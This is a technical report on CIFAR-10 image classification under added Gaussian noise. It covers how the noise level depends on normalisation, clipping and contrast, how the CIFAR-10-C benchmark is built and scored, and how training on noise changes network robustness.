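# CIFAR-10 with added noise as a test of robustness and as a way to compare neural networks with people

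## CIFAR-10 and how noise is added to its images

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers use it to train and test image classifiers, which are programs, now nearly always neural networks, that assign a picture to a class. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created the set at the University of Toronto and named it after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work. The pictures are so small that a modest network can learn to classify them in minutes or even seconds, which helps explain why researchers still use a set that dates from 2009.

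A common way to make the test harder is to add noise. A random number is added to every pixel value, which makes the picture look grainy, like a photograph taken in a dark room. The accuracy a network then loses is a measure of its robustness. People can name what they see in the same noisy pictures, so the method can also compare networks with human vision. Two such experiments on nearly the same images reached opposite conclusions. The results depend a good deal on the exact noise used. The same stated noise level can mean a fourfold difference in the picture, depending on steps that take one line of code each.

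### Where the pictures come from

Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, took the CIFAR-10 photographs from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University had built that collection by searching for English nouns on search engines such as Google, Flickr and Altavista. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun and shrank every picture to 32 × 32 pixels. The search term served as a label for each picture, but a very unreliable one.

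To get accurate labels, Krizhevsky's team paid students by the hour. Each student was given one class and looked through all the pictures found by searching for its name or for narrower terms (cargo ship and frigate for ship), removing those that did not belong. Students kept a picture if it was photo-realistic, showed a single prominent instance of the object, and the class name was a likely answer to "What is in this picture?" The object could be partly hidden or seen from an odd viewpoint as long as the student could still identify it. The team then checked every label. Somebody therefore recognised each photograph in the set at 32 × 32 pixels, but they already knew which class to look for, which is easier than choosing one name out of ten.

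Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. Sedans and SUVs count as automobiles, only big trucks count as trucks, and pickup trucks appear in neither class. Networks train on 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and are tested on the other 10,000, 1,000 per class. Random guessing therefore gives 10% accuracy, the chance level for the rest of this report.

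An observer (a person or network classifying the images) needs very little information to beat chance, however. Six of the classes are animals and four are vehicles. An observer that could only tell animals from vehicles, and guessed within each group, would get one animal in six and one vehicle in four right, for a score of 20%. In Krizhevsky's 2009 experiments, a simple classifier often mistook cats for dogs but seldom mistook an animal for a vehicle, although it sometimes labelled a bird an airplane. A score of 20% on very noisy images may therefore mean only that the rough outline or the background colour is still recognisable.

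In July 2020 MIT withdrew the parent collection and asked researchers to delete their copies, because the automated search had brought in derogatory terms as categories along with offensive images (The Next Web, 2020). The creators said that checking by hand would not have fixed this, since the images are so small that people can find it hard to recognise what they show. CIFAR-10 has its own ten labels and has stayed in circulation. UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page notes the parent collection's retraction but still lists CIFAR-10.

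### Wrong labels and repeated pictures

Some of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known test sets for label errors. They used a network to estimate class probabilities for pictures it had not been trained on, and flagged those whose given label was rated much less likely than another class. This flagged 275 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged picture beside clear examples of both classes, and said whether it showed the given class, the network's alternative, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

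Fifty-four labels failed the workers' check, or 0.54% of the test set. That is about a tenth of the rate found in ImageNet, a much larger collection of web photographs. A majority of workers agreed on the network's alternative in only 18 of the 54 cases. In 32 cases no answer won a majority, and in the other 4 most workers saw neither class. Plain mislabelling thus affects about 0.2% of the pictures, and most of the other failures look more like photographs that nobody can identify with confidence. These rates are lower bounds, since the workers never looked at the 9,725 pictures that the network had not flagged.

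The other flaw is duplicate images. Krizhevsky had removed duplicates by comparing images pixel by pixel, but this check can miss a shifted or recoloured copy of the same photograph. For *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained a small network and used its internal features to find the nearest training picture for every test picture. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar and stopping after twenty clearly different pairs in a row. They found 286 test pictures with a duplicate or a very similar picture in the training set and 39 with one elsewhere in the test set, 3.25% of the test set in total, though none of the pairs was an exact copy. Barz and Denzler mention that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had put the overlap with the training set at 8%. The figure presumably depends heavily on how similar two pictures must be to count.

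A network can get repeated pictures right from memory. In Barz and Denzler's tests, a 110-layer network made no errors on the repeated pictures, against 5.3% on the full test set. When they swapped the repeats for fresh pictures from Tiny Images, the error of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points, and only two of the six changed places in the ranking. This rise probably overstates the effect of memory, because the replacements must have been harder than ordinary test pictures. It amounts to 41 extra errors among at most 325 replaced pictures, an error rate of about 13% or more, while the same networks averaged about 4% on the original test set.

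These flaws matter little for the experiments with noise. If every correct answer a network gave on the 286 pictures came from memory, its score would be at most 2.9 points too high, and wrong labels add about half a point more. Noise often produces far larger differences between observers.

### Accuracy without noise

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier gets right, is now so high that it is little use for judging the best networks. Krizhevsky's dataset page lists an early baseline with an error of 18%, or 11% when the training included altered copies of the pictures. According to *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), the best accuracy in 2011 was 80.5%, and a small network can now pass 94% after a few seconds of training on one graphics processor. The 94% target comes from a training-speed competition that ran from 2017 to 2020, and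 it matches the accuracy that Andrej Karpathy reported for a human in 2011. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) still uses the speed test to compare training methods.

Larger networks first trained on other images do better. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a mid-sized vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, reached 98.4% after further training on CIFAR-10. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% for a 7-billion-parameter network from Meta. The researchers left that network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output.

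An accuracy of 99.6% means 40 errors on the 10,000 test images. Northcutt and colleagues found 54 test labels that a majority of their workers did not support, so a network with only 40 errors must match at least 14 of those labels. It may have learned the original labellers' habits, or those labels may be right and the images just hard. Either way, a further gain of 0.1 percentage points at this level is only ten images, and it would be rash to read much into it.

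The training data of a network that learned from hundreds of millions of web images may also have included the test pictures. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) tested whether this mattered for an earlier generation of large networks by removing near-duplicates of test pictures from the training collection in one experiment and from the test sets in another. The results hardly changed. This does not settle the matter for DINOv3, which learned from different data, but it makes memorization an unlikely explanation for most of the gain.

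### What the noise is

Take one stored value of a picture and call it x. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 3,072 values. The files hold them as whole numbers from 0 to 255; divide by 255 and each lies between 0 (black, or none of that colour) and 1 (white, or the full amount). The noisy value is

x′ = clip(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here ε is a random number from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise SD. About two thirds of the draws fall within one σ of zero and about 95% within two. Each value in each picture gets its own independent draw. The function clip keeps the sum within the permitted range by setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

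In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) follow a typical sequence of steps. They scale each image to the range from 0 to 1, add the noise, clip the values, round them to the 256 levels that an image file can hold, and only then prepare the result for the network. They made their own noisy images because no public set runs from clean pictures to pure noise. CIFAR-10-C, the usual public set of degraded CIFAR-10 pictures, has only five levels of severity, which they kept as the first five of their nine. Other researchers make different choices, four of which affect what a given σ means.

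Some researchers leave the pixels on the 0 to 255 scale, where an SD (σ) of 0.10 on the 0 to 1 scale becomes 25.5. This difference is the least likely to cause mistakes, because 25.5 is obviously not a value on the 0 to 1 scale. Readers could, however, mistake a variance for an SD. Noise with a variance of 0.01 has an SD of 0.10, while noise with an SD of 0.01 is almost invisible.

The effect of noise depends on whether it is added before or after the images are normalised. For most networks, researchers normalise images by subtracting the average of each colour channel and dividing by the channel's SD. *Tucker Attention* (2026), a paper on more efficient transformers, lists the CIFAR-10 averages as 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465 for red, green and blue, and the SDs as 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616. Dividing by about 0.25 makes differences between pixel values four times larger, so noise with an SD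 of 0.10 added after normalisation is equal to noise of only about 0.025 on the original pixels. To reproduce σ = 0.75 after normalisation, a researcher would have to add noise with an SD of about 3.

The normalisation constants also vary. The same paper divides by 0.5 for ImageNet pictures, so noise of 0.10 added after normalisation would equal 0.05 on the original pixels. Normalisation also changes the limits for clipping. In CIFAR-10's red channel, black becomes −1.99 and full red becomes +2.06, so clipping to the range from 0 to 1 would set every value darker than average to 0.

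In the definition above, the red, green and blue values of each pixel get independent noise, which shows up as coloured speckle. Using the same noise for all three channels, or turning the image grey first, gives grey speckle, which affects brightness more at the same σ. An observer that averages the three channels reduces independent noise to σ/√3, but averaging does not reduce noise that is identical in all three. At σ = 0.75, before clipping, the brightness noise is 0.43 if the channels get independent noise and 0.75 if they share it. Independent noise also distorts colour, so which kind is worse depends on how much the observer relies on colour.

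Saving the noisy picture as an ordinary image file rounds each value to the nearest of 256 levels, which are 0.004 apart. The rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.001, which is negligible compared with even the mildest noise in use, at about 0.05.

### How large the noise is

One way to measure the size of a change to a picture is to treat its 3,072 values as coordinates and calculate the distance between the old point and the new one. The noise moves each coordinate by about σ, so the distance is about σ × √3072, or 55.4σ. For σ = 0.10, the distance is about 5.5, and it varies from one picture to the next by only about 0.07 either way because the noise consists of so many independent draws. This measure is useful because researchers who study deliberately harmful changes often state their limits in the same terms.

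Distance alone doesn't show how large the noise is relative to the signal, which here is the variation among the pixel values. The channel SDs above are all close to 0.25. The green channel counts most towards perceived brightness, and its SD of about 0.24 gives a signal variance of 0.058. At σ = 0.05 the noise variance is 0.0025, and the signal variance is 23 times as large. At σ = 0.75 the noise variance is 0.56, about ten times the signal variance.

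| Noise SD (0 to 1 scale) | Same on the 0 to 255 scale | Typical length of the change, before clipping | Share of mid-grey values clipped | Signal variance ÷ noise variance, before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 2.8 | practically none | 23 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 5.5 | less than one in a million | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 13.9 | 5% | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 128 | 27.7 | 32% | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 191 | 41.6 | 50% | 0.10 |

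These ratios are for single values, but an observer can combine neighbouring values. Krizhevsky's 2009 report points out that neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, while the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next. Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels therefore cuts the noise variance by a factor of 16, from 0.56 to 0.035, but keeps most of the signal variance of 0.058. The resulting 8 × 8 image is poor, but its signal is stronger than its noise, so the task is not hopeless even when the original noise variance is ten times the signal variance.

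The signal figure of 0.24 slightly overstates the useful signal, though, because it is calculated from all the images pooled together. It therefore includes differences in overall brightness between photographs, which don't help much in telling a deer from a horse.

### What clipping does

A mid-grey value, 0.5, is clipped only if the noise moves it by more than 0.5. At σ = 0.05 that would take a draw more than ten standard deviations from the mean, which practically never happens. At σ = 0.75 it takes only two thirds of a standard deviation, and about half of all draws go that far. For a fully black value, every negative draw is clipped to 0 whatever the σ, so even mild noise is clipped half the time in a black background and brightens it slightly.

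At σ = 0.75, clipping makes the image look very different from a photograph with Gaussian noise added. If each channel has its own noise, about seven in eight mid-grey pixels end up with at least one colour at its minimum or maximum, and the result looks like confetti. Clipping also reduces the SD of the noise in a mid-grey value from 0.75 to 0.41, so the noise on the screen is little more than half as strong as the reported σ.

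Clipping reduces the noise, but it also weakens the picture. At σ = 0.75, a black value averages 0.27 over many draws and a white one 0.73, because black can only move up and white can only move down. This removes over half of the contrast, and the ratio of signal to noise variance falls from about 1 in 10 to roughly 1 in 12. By this rough estimate, clipping makes the task slightly harder, but the larger problem is that it makes results harder to interpret. Calculations that treat noise as a simple addition with a known variance work well at σ = 0.05 but fail badly at σ = 0.75.

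Researchers don't have to clip the noisy images they give a network, since it can process pixel values below 0 or above 1. They do have to clip the images they show people, because screens and image files limit values to that range. A study spoils the comparison if it shows people the clipped image, gives the network the unclipped one, and reports the same σ for both.

### Lowering the contrast first

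There is a way round clipping, which is to make room for the noise beforehand. The researcher pulls every value towards mid-grey by a factor c and adds the noise afterwards:

x′ = clip(0.5 + c(x − 0.5) + ε).

With c = 0.2, black becomes 0.4 and white becomes 0.6, so even the most extreme values are 0.4 away from the nearest limit.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) similarly cut contrast to 20% in *SATBench*, a study in which people and networks named objects in ImageNet photographs. They also turned the pictures grey because they considered additive noise "ill-defined" for colour images. That description is rather strong, since adding noise to colour values is well defined. However, the term "Gaussian noise" doesn't specify whether the colour channels share the same noise, and using grey pictures avoids having to choose.

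Lowering the contrast weakens the signal. At 20% contrast, the signal's SD falls from 0.24 to 0.048 and its variance falls to one twenty-fifth of the original, so the same noise does much more damage. The damage depends on σ/c, the ratio of the noise SD to the contrast. Noise of 0.05 at 20% contrast is as bad, relative to the signal, as noise of 0.25 at full contrast. Two experiments with the same σ but different contrast therefore have different effective noise levels.

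Lowering the contrast has the benefit of keeping the noise very nearly Gaussian. At 20% contrast, σ = 0.15 gives the same signal-to-noise ratio as σ = 0.75 at full contrast. Clipping then affects about 0.1% of mid-grey values and 0.4% of the blackest and whitest ones, compared with half at full contrast.

People may do worse on low-contrast images even without noise. Subramanian and colleagues checked for this and found that neither converting the images to grey nor lowering their contrast significantly reduced human performance. A network trained only on full-contrast photographs may make errors that are due as much to the low contrast as to the noise. Researchers can address this by training the network on low-contrast images or by stretching the pixel values back out before testing.

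### Screens and viewing distance

The displayed size of a picture affects how people see it, but not the array of numbers a network receives. Subramanian and colleagues enlarged their pictures to 400 × 400 screen pixels and estimated that each measured about 4 cm across at a viewing distance of about 57 cm. At that distance, one centimetre spans one degree of the visual field. A CIFAR-10 picture shown at the same size would have eight of its original pixels per degree, each a plainly visible square 1.25 mm wide.

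If the viewer moves back to twice the distance, the noise on the screen stays the same, but each square degree of view contains four times as many noisy squares. The noise's spectral density, which for independent pixels is the variance times the visual area of one pixel, therefore falls to a quarter. At a little over 4 m, the squares would shrink to about a sixtieth of a degree, close to the limit of normal eyesight, and the eye would start to average them, making the grain fade. But the object shrinks too, and at 4 m the whole picture looks about as wide as the full moon. Moving back therefore makes the object easier to recognize up to a point and then harder, even though σ stays the same.

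The participants in that study took part online, on their own screens, so the 57 cm is a guess at an average, and the noise that reached the eye must have differed from person to person. This may not have mattered much, since Subramanian and colleagues saw little difference between their online data and very similar data from in-person sessions with CIFAR-10 images.

Software can also enlarge the pictures before they reach the network. *Tucker Attention* enlarges them to 224 × 224 for its transformers, and the DINOv3 tests use 512 × 512, which makes each original CIFAR-10 pixel fill one of the 16 × 16 patches that the network takes in. If the noise is already in the small picture, enlarging it turns each noisy pixel into a noisy block and neither adds nor removes information. If the noise is added after enlargement to 512 × 512, each original pixel has become 256 copies, each with its own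 draw of noise, and the average of those draws has an SD of σ/16. Before clipping, noise of 0.75 then does about as much harm as noise of 0.05 in the small picture. These are the noise levels in the bottom and top rows of the table.

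## How accurate networks are on noisy CIFAR-10, and what training on noise changes

Many of the published scores for networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images come from CIFAR-10-C, a public set of degraded test pictures. Its strongest Gaussian noise has an SD of only 0.10, far below the 0.75 at the bottom of the table above, but ordinary networks lose a lot of accuracy even in that range. Adding noise to the training images recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it also makes the score harder to interpret, because a network trained on the test noise may be no better at handling anything else.

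### How CIFAR-10-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a set of degraded ImageNet photographs called ImageNet-C and made CIFAR-10-C as a smaller edition of it. They applied 15 types of corruption to the test pictures, each at five levels of severity. The types fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
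- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Shot noise imitates the randomness of light itself. Impulse noise turns scattered values to an extreme, as a bit error in a camera might.

That makes 75 degraded copies of the 10,000-picture test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption per family, so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main 15. With these four extras (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), the loading code in the detectors software library lists 19 types. Some researchers average over 15 types and others over all 19, so published averages can differ for that reason alone.

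Each file in the set holds the same test pictures at five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5, according to the download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The noise is already in the files, so everyone tests on the same random noise. With 10,000 pictures per level, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 0.4 percentage points.

The noise levels depend on the size of the picture. Another library, yamle, adapts the benchmark's corruption functions. It adds the noise on the 0 to 1 scale and then clips the result. For pictures of up to 32 pixels a side, it uses the following standard deviations.

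| Severity | Noise SD (0 to 1 scale) | Same on the 0 to 255 scale | Typical length of the change, before clipping | Signal variance ÷ noise variance, before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 10 | 2.2 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 15 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 20 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 23 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 26 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The SD rises by half from severity 1 to 2 but only by a ninth from 4 to 5, so a graph plotted against severity makes the last part of the decline look gentler than it is. Even at severity 5, the signal is still well above the noise.

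A severity number also means different things in the two benchmarks. For pictures larger than 64 pixels, the same code uses larger SDs, from 0.08 to 0.38, but the severity levels aren't directly comparable because an ImageNet network has many more pixels to average over. Shrinking a 224-pixel ImageNet picture to 32 pixels would average 49 pixels into one and cut noise with an SD of 0.38 to about 0.054, ignoring clipping, which is less than the second level of CIFAR-10-C.

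### How the errors become one score

Hendrycks and Dietterich start from the error rate, the share of pictures that a network gets wrong. Write E(s, c) for the error at severity s of corruption c. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] ÷ [E₀(1, c) + … + E₀(5, c)],

where E₀ is the error of a reference network. The mean of the 15 corruption errors is the mCE. Dividing by the reference makes up for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others: fog, for example, usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. On ImageNet-C the reference is AlexNet, a network from 2012. Any other would do, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, including an imaginary one that is always wrong. In that case the score is simply the average error, which is what several of the CIFAR-10-C results below report.

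The original ImageNet-C scores are out of date, but they show the effect of dividing by AlexNet's errors. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures and 80% as many in Gaussian noise, so its improvement was much smaller in noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version of the score, which subtracts each network's clean error from its errors on corrupted pictures before dividing. By that measure, many of the newer networks were worse than AlexNet.

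Absolute and relative scores can still disagree about which network is more robust. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, trained small transformers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on all 19 corruptions. Their standard transformer fell from 71.5% accuracy on clean images to 50.3% at severity 5, while a version with their own attention mechanism fell from 75.9% to 51.4%. The version with their mechanism was more accurate at every severity, but it lost 24.5 points, compared with 21.2 for the standard one.

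### How an average can hide a collapse

Gaussian noise is one of 15 corruptions, so it contributes a fifteenth of the average. If a network gets 90% of the pictures right under the other 14 corruptions but only guesses under Gaussian noise, getting 10% right, its average accuracy is 84.7%. That is almost the same as the average for a network that gets 85% right under every corruption. If the first network guesses only at severity 5 of Gaussian noise, its average is 88.9%, clearly higher than the second network's.

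Real results show a milder form of this. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) compares three concept models on CIFAR-10-C. A concept model first scores a picture for features a person could name, such as wings, and then chooses the class from those scores. The paper's own model, SEG-MIL-CBM, also divides the picture into regions. The table gives errors averaged over the five severities. The family and overall averages are calculated from the paper's figures for individual corruptions.

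| Corruptions | SEG-MIL-CBM | Label-Free-CBM | Post-hoc-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise alone | 46% | 63% | 80% |
| Noise (3 types) | 48% | 58% | 74% |
| Blur (4 types) | 35% | 42% | 56% |
| Weather (4 types) | 28% | 26% | 37% |
| Digital (4 types) | 35% | 36% | 54% |
| All 15 types | 36% | 39% | 54% |

SEG-MIL-CBM and Label-Free-CBM differ by 3.5 points on the overall average. The gap is 17 points under Gaussian noise, and the order reverses in bad weather. The best choice for noisy images from a dim room should therefore differ from the best choice for a snowy road, and the overall average doesn't help with either decision.

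Post-hoc-CBM classifies about 20% of images correctly in Gaussian noise. An observer who could only tell animals from vehicles, and guessed the class within each group, would get the same score, so the model may have lost nearly everything except that distinction. SEG-MIL-CBM uses three large pretrained models to find concepts and regions, but it still misclassified nearly half the images in noise with an SD of at most 0.10.

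### An ordinary network in noise

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) trained a more typical classifier, a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50), on clean CIFAR-10 images with the usual cropping and flipping. Its accuracy was 94.1% on clean test images and 84% on images with noise at severity 1, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 6% to 16%. Gaussian noise at that severity is faint, with an SD of only 0.04. The 84% pools Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, so accuracy on Gaussian noise alone could be somewhat higher or lower.

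A much smaller network in the same experiment fell from 75.2% to 67%. It lost eight points while the ResNet-18 lost ten, but it started from a lower accuracy, and the ResNet-18 was still far ahead on the noisy images. This fits Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding on ImageNet that more accurate networks stay ahead when the pictures are corrupted, mostly because they were more accurate to begin with.

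Mitra and colleagues mainly studied a cascade of the two networks. The small one classifies a picture if it gives some class a probability of at least 0.7, and otherwise passes the picture to the ResNet-18. The cascade got 92.2% of clean pictures right, using about 60% of the energy that the ResNet-18 uses alone. Its accuracy on noisy pictures fell from 58% at severity 1 to 38% at severity 5, while under the weather corruptions it stayed between 75% and 90%. The cascade probably does badly in noise because the small network still gives wrong classes a probability of at least 0.7, so it doesn't pass those pictures to the more accurate ResNet-18.

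These numbers do not fit together well, however. A small network that scores 67% alone should score above 67% when it passes its doubtful pictures to a better network. The score could only drop to 58% if the ResNet-18 did worse than the small network on the pictures it received. Perhaps the extra training for the cascade made the small network worse in noise. I trust the 84% more than the range for the cascade.

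### Training on noise, step by step

Noise training changes very little in the training program. At each step the program takes a small batch of pictures, often 128. For each picture it decides, with probability p, whether to add noise. If so, it adds fresh noise with the chosen σ, in the way described earlier. The label stays the same, so a noisy cat is still a cat. The network then gives each class a probability, and the program computes the loss, which is −ln q, where q is the probability of the right class. Finally it adjusts the network's weights a little to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Over the whole training set it is reducing

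L = (1 − p) × average of ℓ(x, y) + p × average of ℓ(x + ε, y),

where ℓ(x, y) is the loss on picture x with label y, and ε is the noise.

For small σ, a standard approximation shows what the second term does. Noise pushes each pixel value up as often as down, so the effect of the slope of the loss cancels out on average, and what remains is the curvature:

average of ℓ(x + ε, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of ℓ over all 3,072 values).

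Training on noise therefore penalizes the network if its loss curves upwards steeply around a training picture. The penalty grows with σ², so it is nine times as large for noise of 0.3 as for noise of 0.1. At 0.5 the approximation is no longer accurate, because the noise typically moves a picture by 27.7, while two CIFAR-10 photographs picked at random are only about 19 apart. The network can still learn to classify such pictures because a random direction almost never leads towards another photograph.

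Even a small share p of noisy pictures has a large effect on training. A network that has nearly finished learning the clean pictures might give the right class a probability of 99%, which is a loss of about 0.01. On a noisy picture it can only guess, so the right class gets 10% and the loss is 2.3. If 5% of the pictures are noisy, they contribute 0.115 to the average loss, while the clean ones contribute less than 0.01. The noisy pictures therefore dominate the training until the network can handle them, and after that a larger share adds little.

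### How much noise is enough

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, of which 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were noisy. The noise had an SD of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. They repeated each run ten times and tested every network on clean pictures and on pictures with the same noise as in its training. The baseline network, trained only on clean pictures, got 92.9% of the clean test pictures right.

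Adding noise to just 5% of the training pictures substantially raised accuracy on the noisy test pictures, and accuracy levelled off beyond about 10%, roughly as the calculation above would suggest. Training with σ = 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, whatever share of the training pictures was noisy. Training with σ = 0.3 or 0.5 reduced it more, and the loss grew with the noisy share.

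Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues plot accuracy under Gaussian noise but discuss the curves without exact values. They give rough numbers for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered values black or white. When this noise affected a fifth of the values, the network trained only on clean pictures got about 25% right. With 10% to 20% of the training pictures noisy, accuracy rose to about 91%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from about 92% to 91%. This doesn't imply 91% accuracy in Gaussian noise of 0.5, which changes every value. Salt-and-pepper noise at this level leaves four fifths of the values unchanged, and a network can learn to fill in the rest from their neighbours.

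The networks trained with σ = 0.5 did worse on their noisy test pictures than those trained with weaker noise. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues suggest that such strong noise hinders training. But these networks were also tested on noisier pictures, which any observer would find harder to classify. The noise variance is over four times the signal variance at σ = 0.5, and less than a fifth of it at σ = 0.1. Finding the best σ for training would require testing every network at every noise level.

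The paper also does not specify whether the noise was added before or after the pictures were normalised. If it was added after, a σ of 0.5 would equal only about 0.12 on the original pixels, little more than severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C.

### Noise the network has practised on

In this experiment, each network was tested on the same kind and strength of noise it was trained on. A high score therefore means the network has learned to classify pictures with that noise, which is useful to an engineer who knows what noise the camera will produce. It is weak evidence of general robustness, because testing that requires conditions that were absent from training.

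Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted their benchmark to measure general robustness, so they ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to state it clearly if they do. They cite earlier work by Robert Geirhos and colleagues in which networks trained on one type of distortion did not get better at others. They argue that people, by contrast, cope well with distortions they have never seen, such as a new photo filter. The experiments below address whether it is fair to compare a noise-trained network with a person.

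The rule is hard to enforce. It allows training with other distortions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich mention uniform noise as an example. Uniform noise draws every number between two limits with equal probability. With limits of −0.17 and +0.17, its SD is 0.10, the same as Gaussian noise at severity 5. Single values are distributed a bit differently under the two kinds of noise, but averages of 16 neighbouring values are distributed almost identically, because the average of many independent uniform draws is close to Gaussian. Networks combine neighbouring values in their first layer, so a researcher could follow the rule and still train a network on noise that is practically the same as the test noise.

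Noise training can also help with corruptions that look nothing like noise. Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian and speckle noise and tuned the amount. The network easily matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, and they found that the benefit carried over surprisingly well to corruptions it had not seen in training. This result can be reconciled with the earlier failures by looking at which corruptions the network handled better.

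### Why some corruptions improve and others get worse

Dong Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2019 based on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves, in which the low frequencies form broad patches of light, dark and colour, and the high frequencies form edges and fine texture. Most of the variance in a photograph is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has, on average, the same strength at every frequency, so it obscures the fine detail first.

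Noise obscures the difference between two neighbouring pixels more than it obscures their average. Suppose each pixel has the signal variance of 0.058 from before, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9. The average, a crude low-frequency feature, then has a signal variance of about 0.055, while the difference, a crude high-frequency feature, has one of about 0.012. Noise with σ = 0.10 adds a variance of 0.005 to the average and 0.020 to the difference. The signal variance is therefore about 11 times the noise variance in the average, but only about 0.6 times the noise variance in the difference. A network that relies on differences between neighbours will do badly in noise that hardly affects one that relies on averages.

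Training on noise tends to lead a network to rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. Blur then does less harm too, since it mostly removes the fine detail that the network now relies on less. This would explain how a network can improve on corruptions it has never seen.

Yin and colleagues found that noise training made networks more robust to corruptions concentrated in the high frequencies and less robust to those concentrated in the low ones, including fog and contrast loss. Fog disturbs the low frequencies because it lays a smooth haze over the picture. Low contrast is especially difficult for a network trained with noise of 0.10, which has learned to ignore most small differences between pixel values. At 20% contrast, the SD of the signal itself is only 0.048, so the network may well treat the whole object as noise.

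The frequency account also makes sense of the averages. Noise, most types of blur, pixelation and JPEG compression all damage fine detail, and together they make up more than half of the 15 corruptions. A method that makes a network rely more on coarse structure will therefore raise its CIFAR-10-C average, even if it lowers accuracy on foggy images. If Hendrycks and Dietterich had included more corruptions like fog and fewer like noise, the average would favour noise training less.

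### Mixing many alterations

One response is to train on a greater variety of altered pictures. The best-known method is AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It puts a training picture through several short chains of random operations, such as rotation, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels, then blends the results with one another and with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network for giving different answers for the original and two such blends. To follow the benchmark's rule, Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness.

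None of AugMix's operations adds independent noise to each pixel. If AugMix improves accuracy under Gaussian noise, it has to do so indirectly, by making the network depend less on any single feature of the picture. This makes the result more interesting than a noise-trained network's score on the same pictures, because the AugMix network was not trained on this kind of noise.

A corruption left out of training can still resemble the training pictures. In 2021, Eric Mintun and colleagues measured how similar the pictures produced by various training recipes were to those in the corruption benchmarks. Recipes helped most with corruptions that resembled the pictures they produced. When the researchers built new corruptions designed to be unlike the old ones, some of the recipes lost much of their advantage. Much of an improvement on CIFAR-10-C may therefore come from a chance resemblance between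 the training pictures and the 15 standard corruptions. For Gaussian noise, a simple check is to look for whatever in the training pictures most resembled grain.

### Adapting to the test images

Researchers can also leave the training unchanged and adjust the network once the noisy pictures arrive, which is called test-time adaptation. The network gets no labels for these pictures, but it can still learn something from them.

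The simplest method is to recompute the normalisation statistics. Many networks contain layers that subtract the mean of each internal feature and divide by its SD, using averages of these means and SDs stored during training. The stored values are wrong for noisy pictures. In the example with two pixels, noise of 0.10 raises the SD of the difference from about 0.11 to 0.18. A layer that still divides by the old SD outputs values that are 65% too spread out, and every later layer receives inputs on a scale that did not occur in training. Recomputing the means and SDs on a batch of noisy pictures corrects the scale but does not remove the noise, so the signal in the difference is still only about 0.6 times as strong as the noise.

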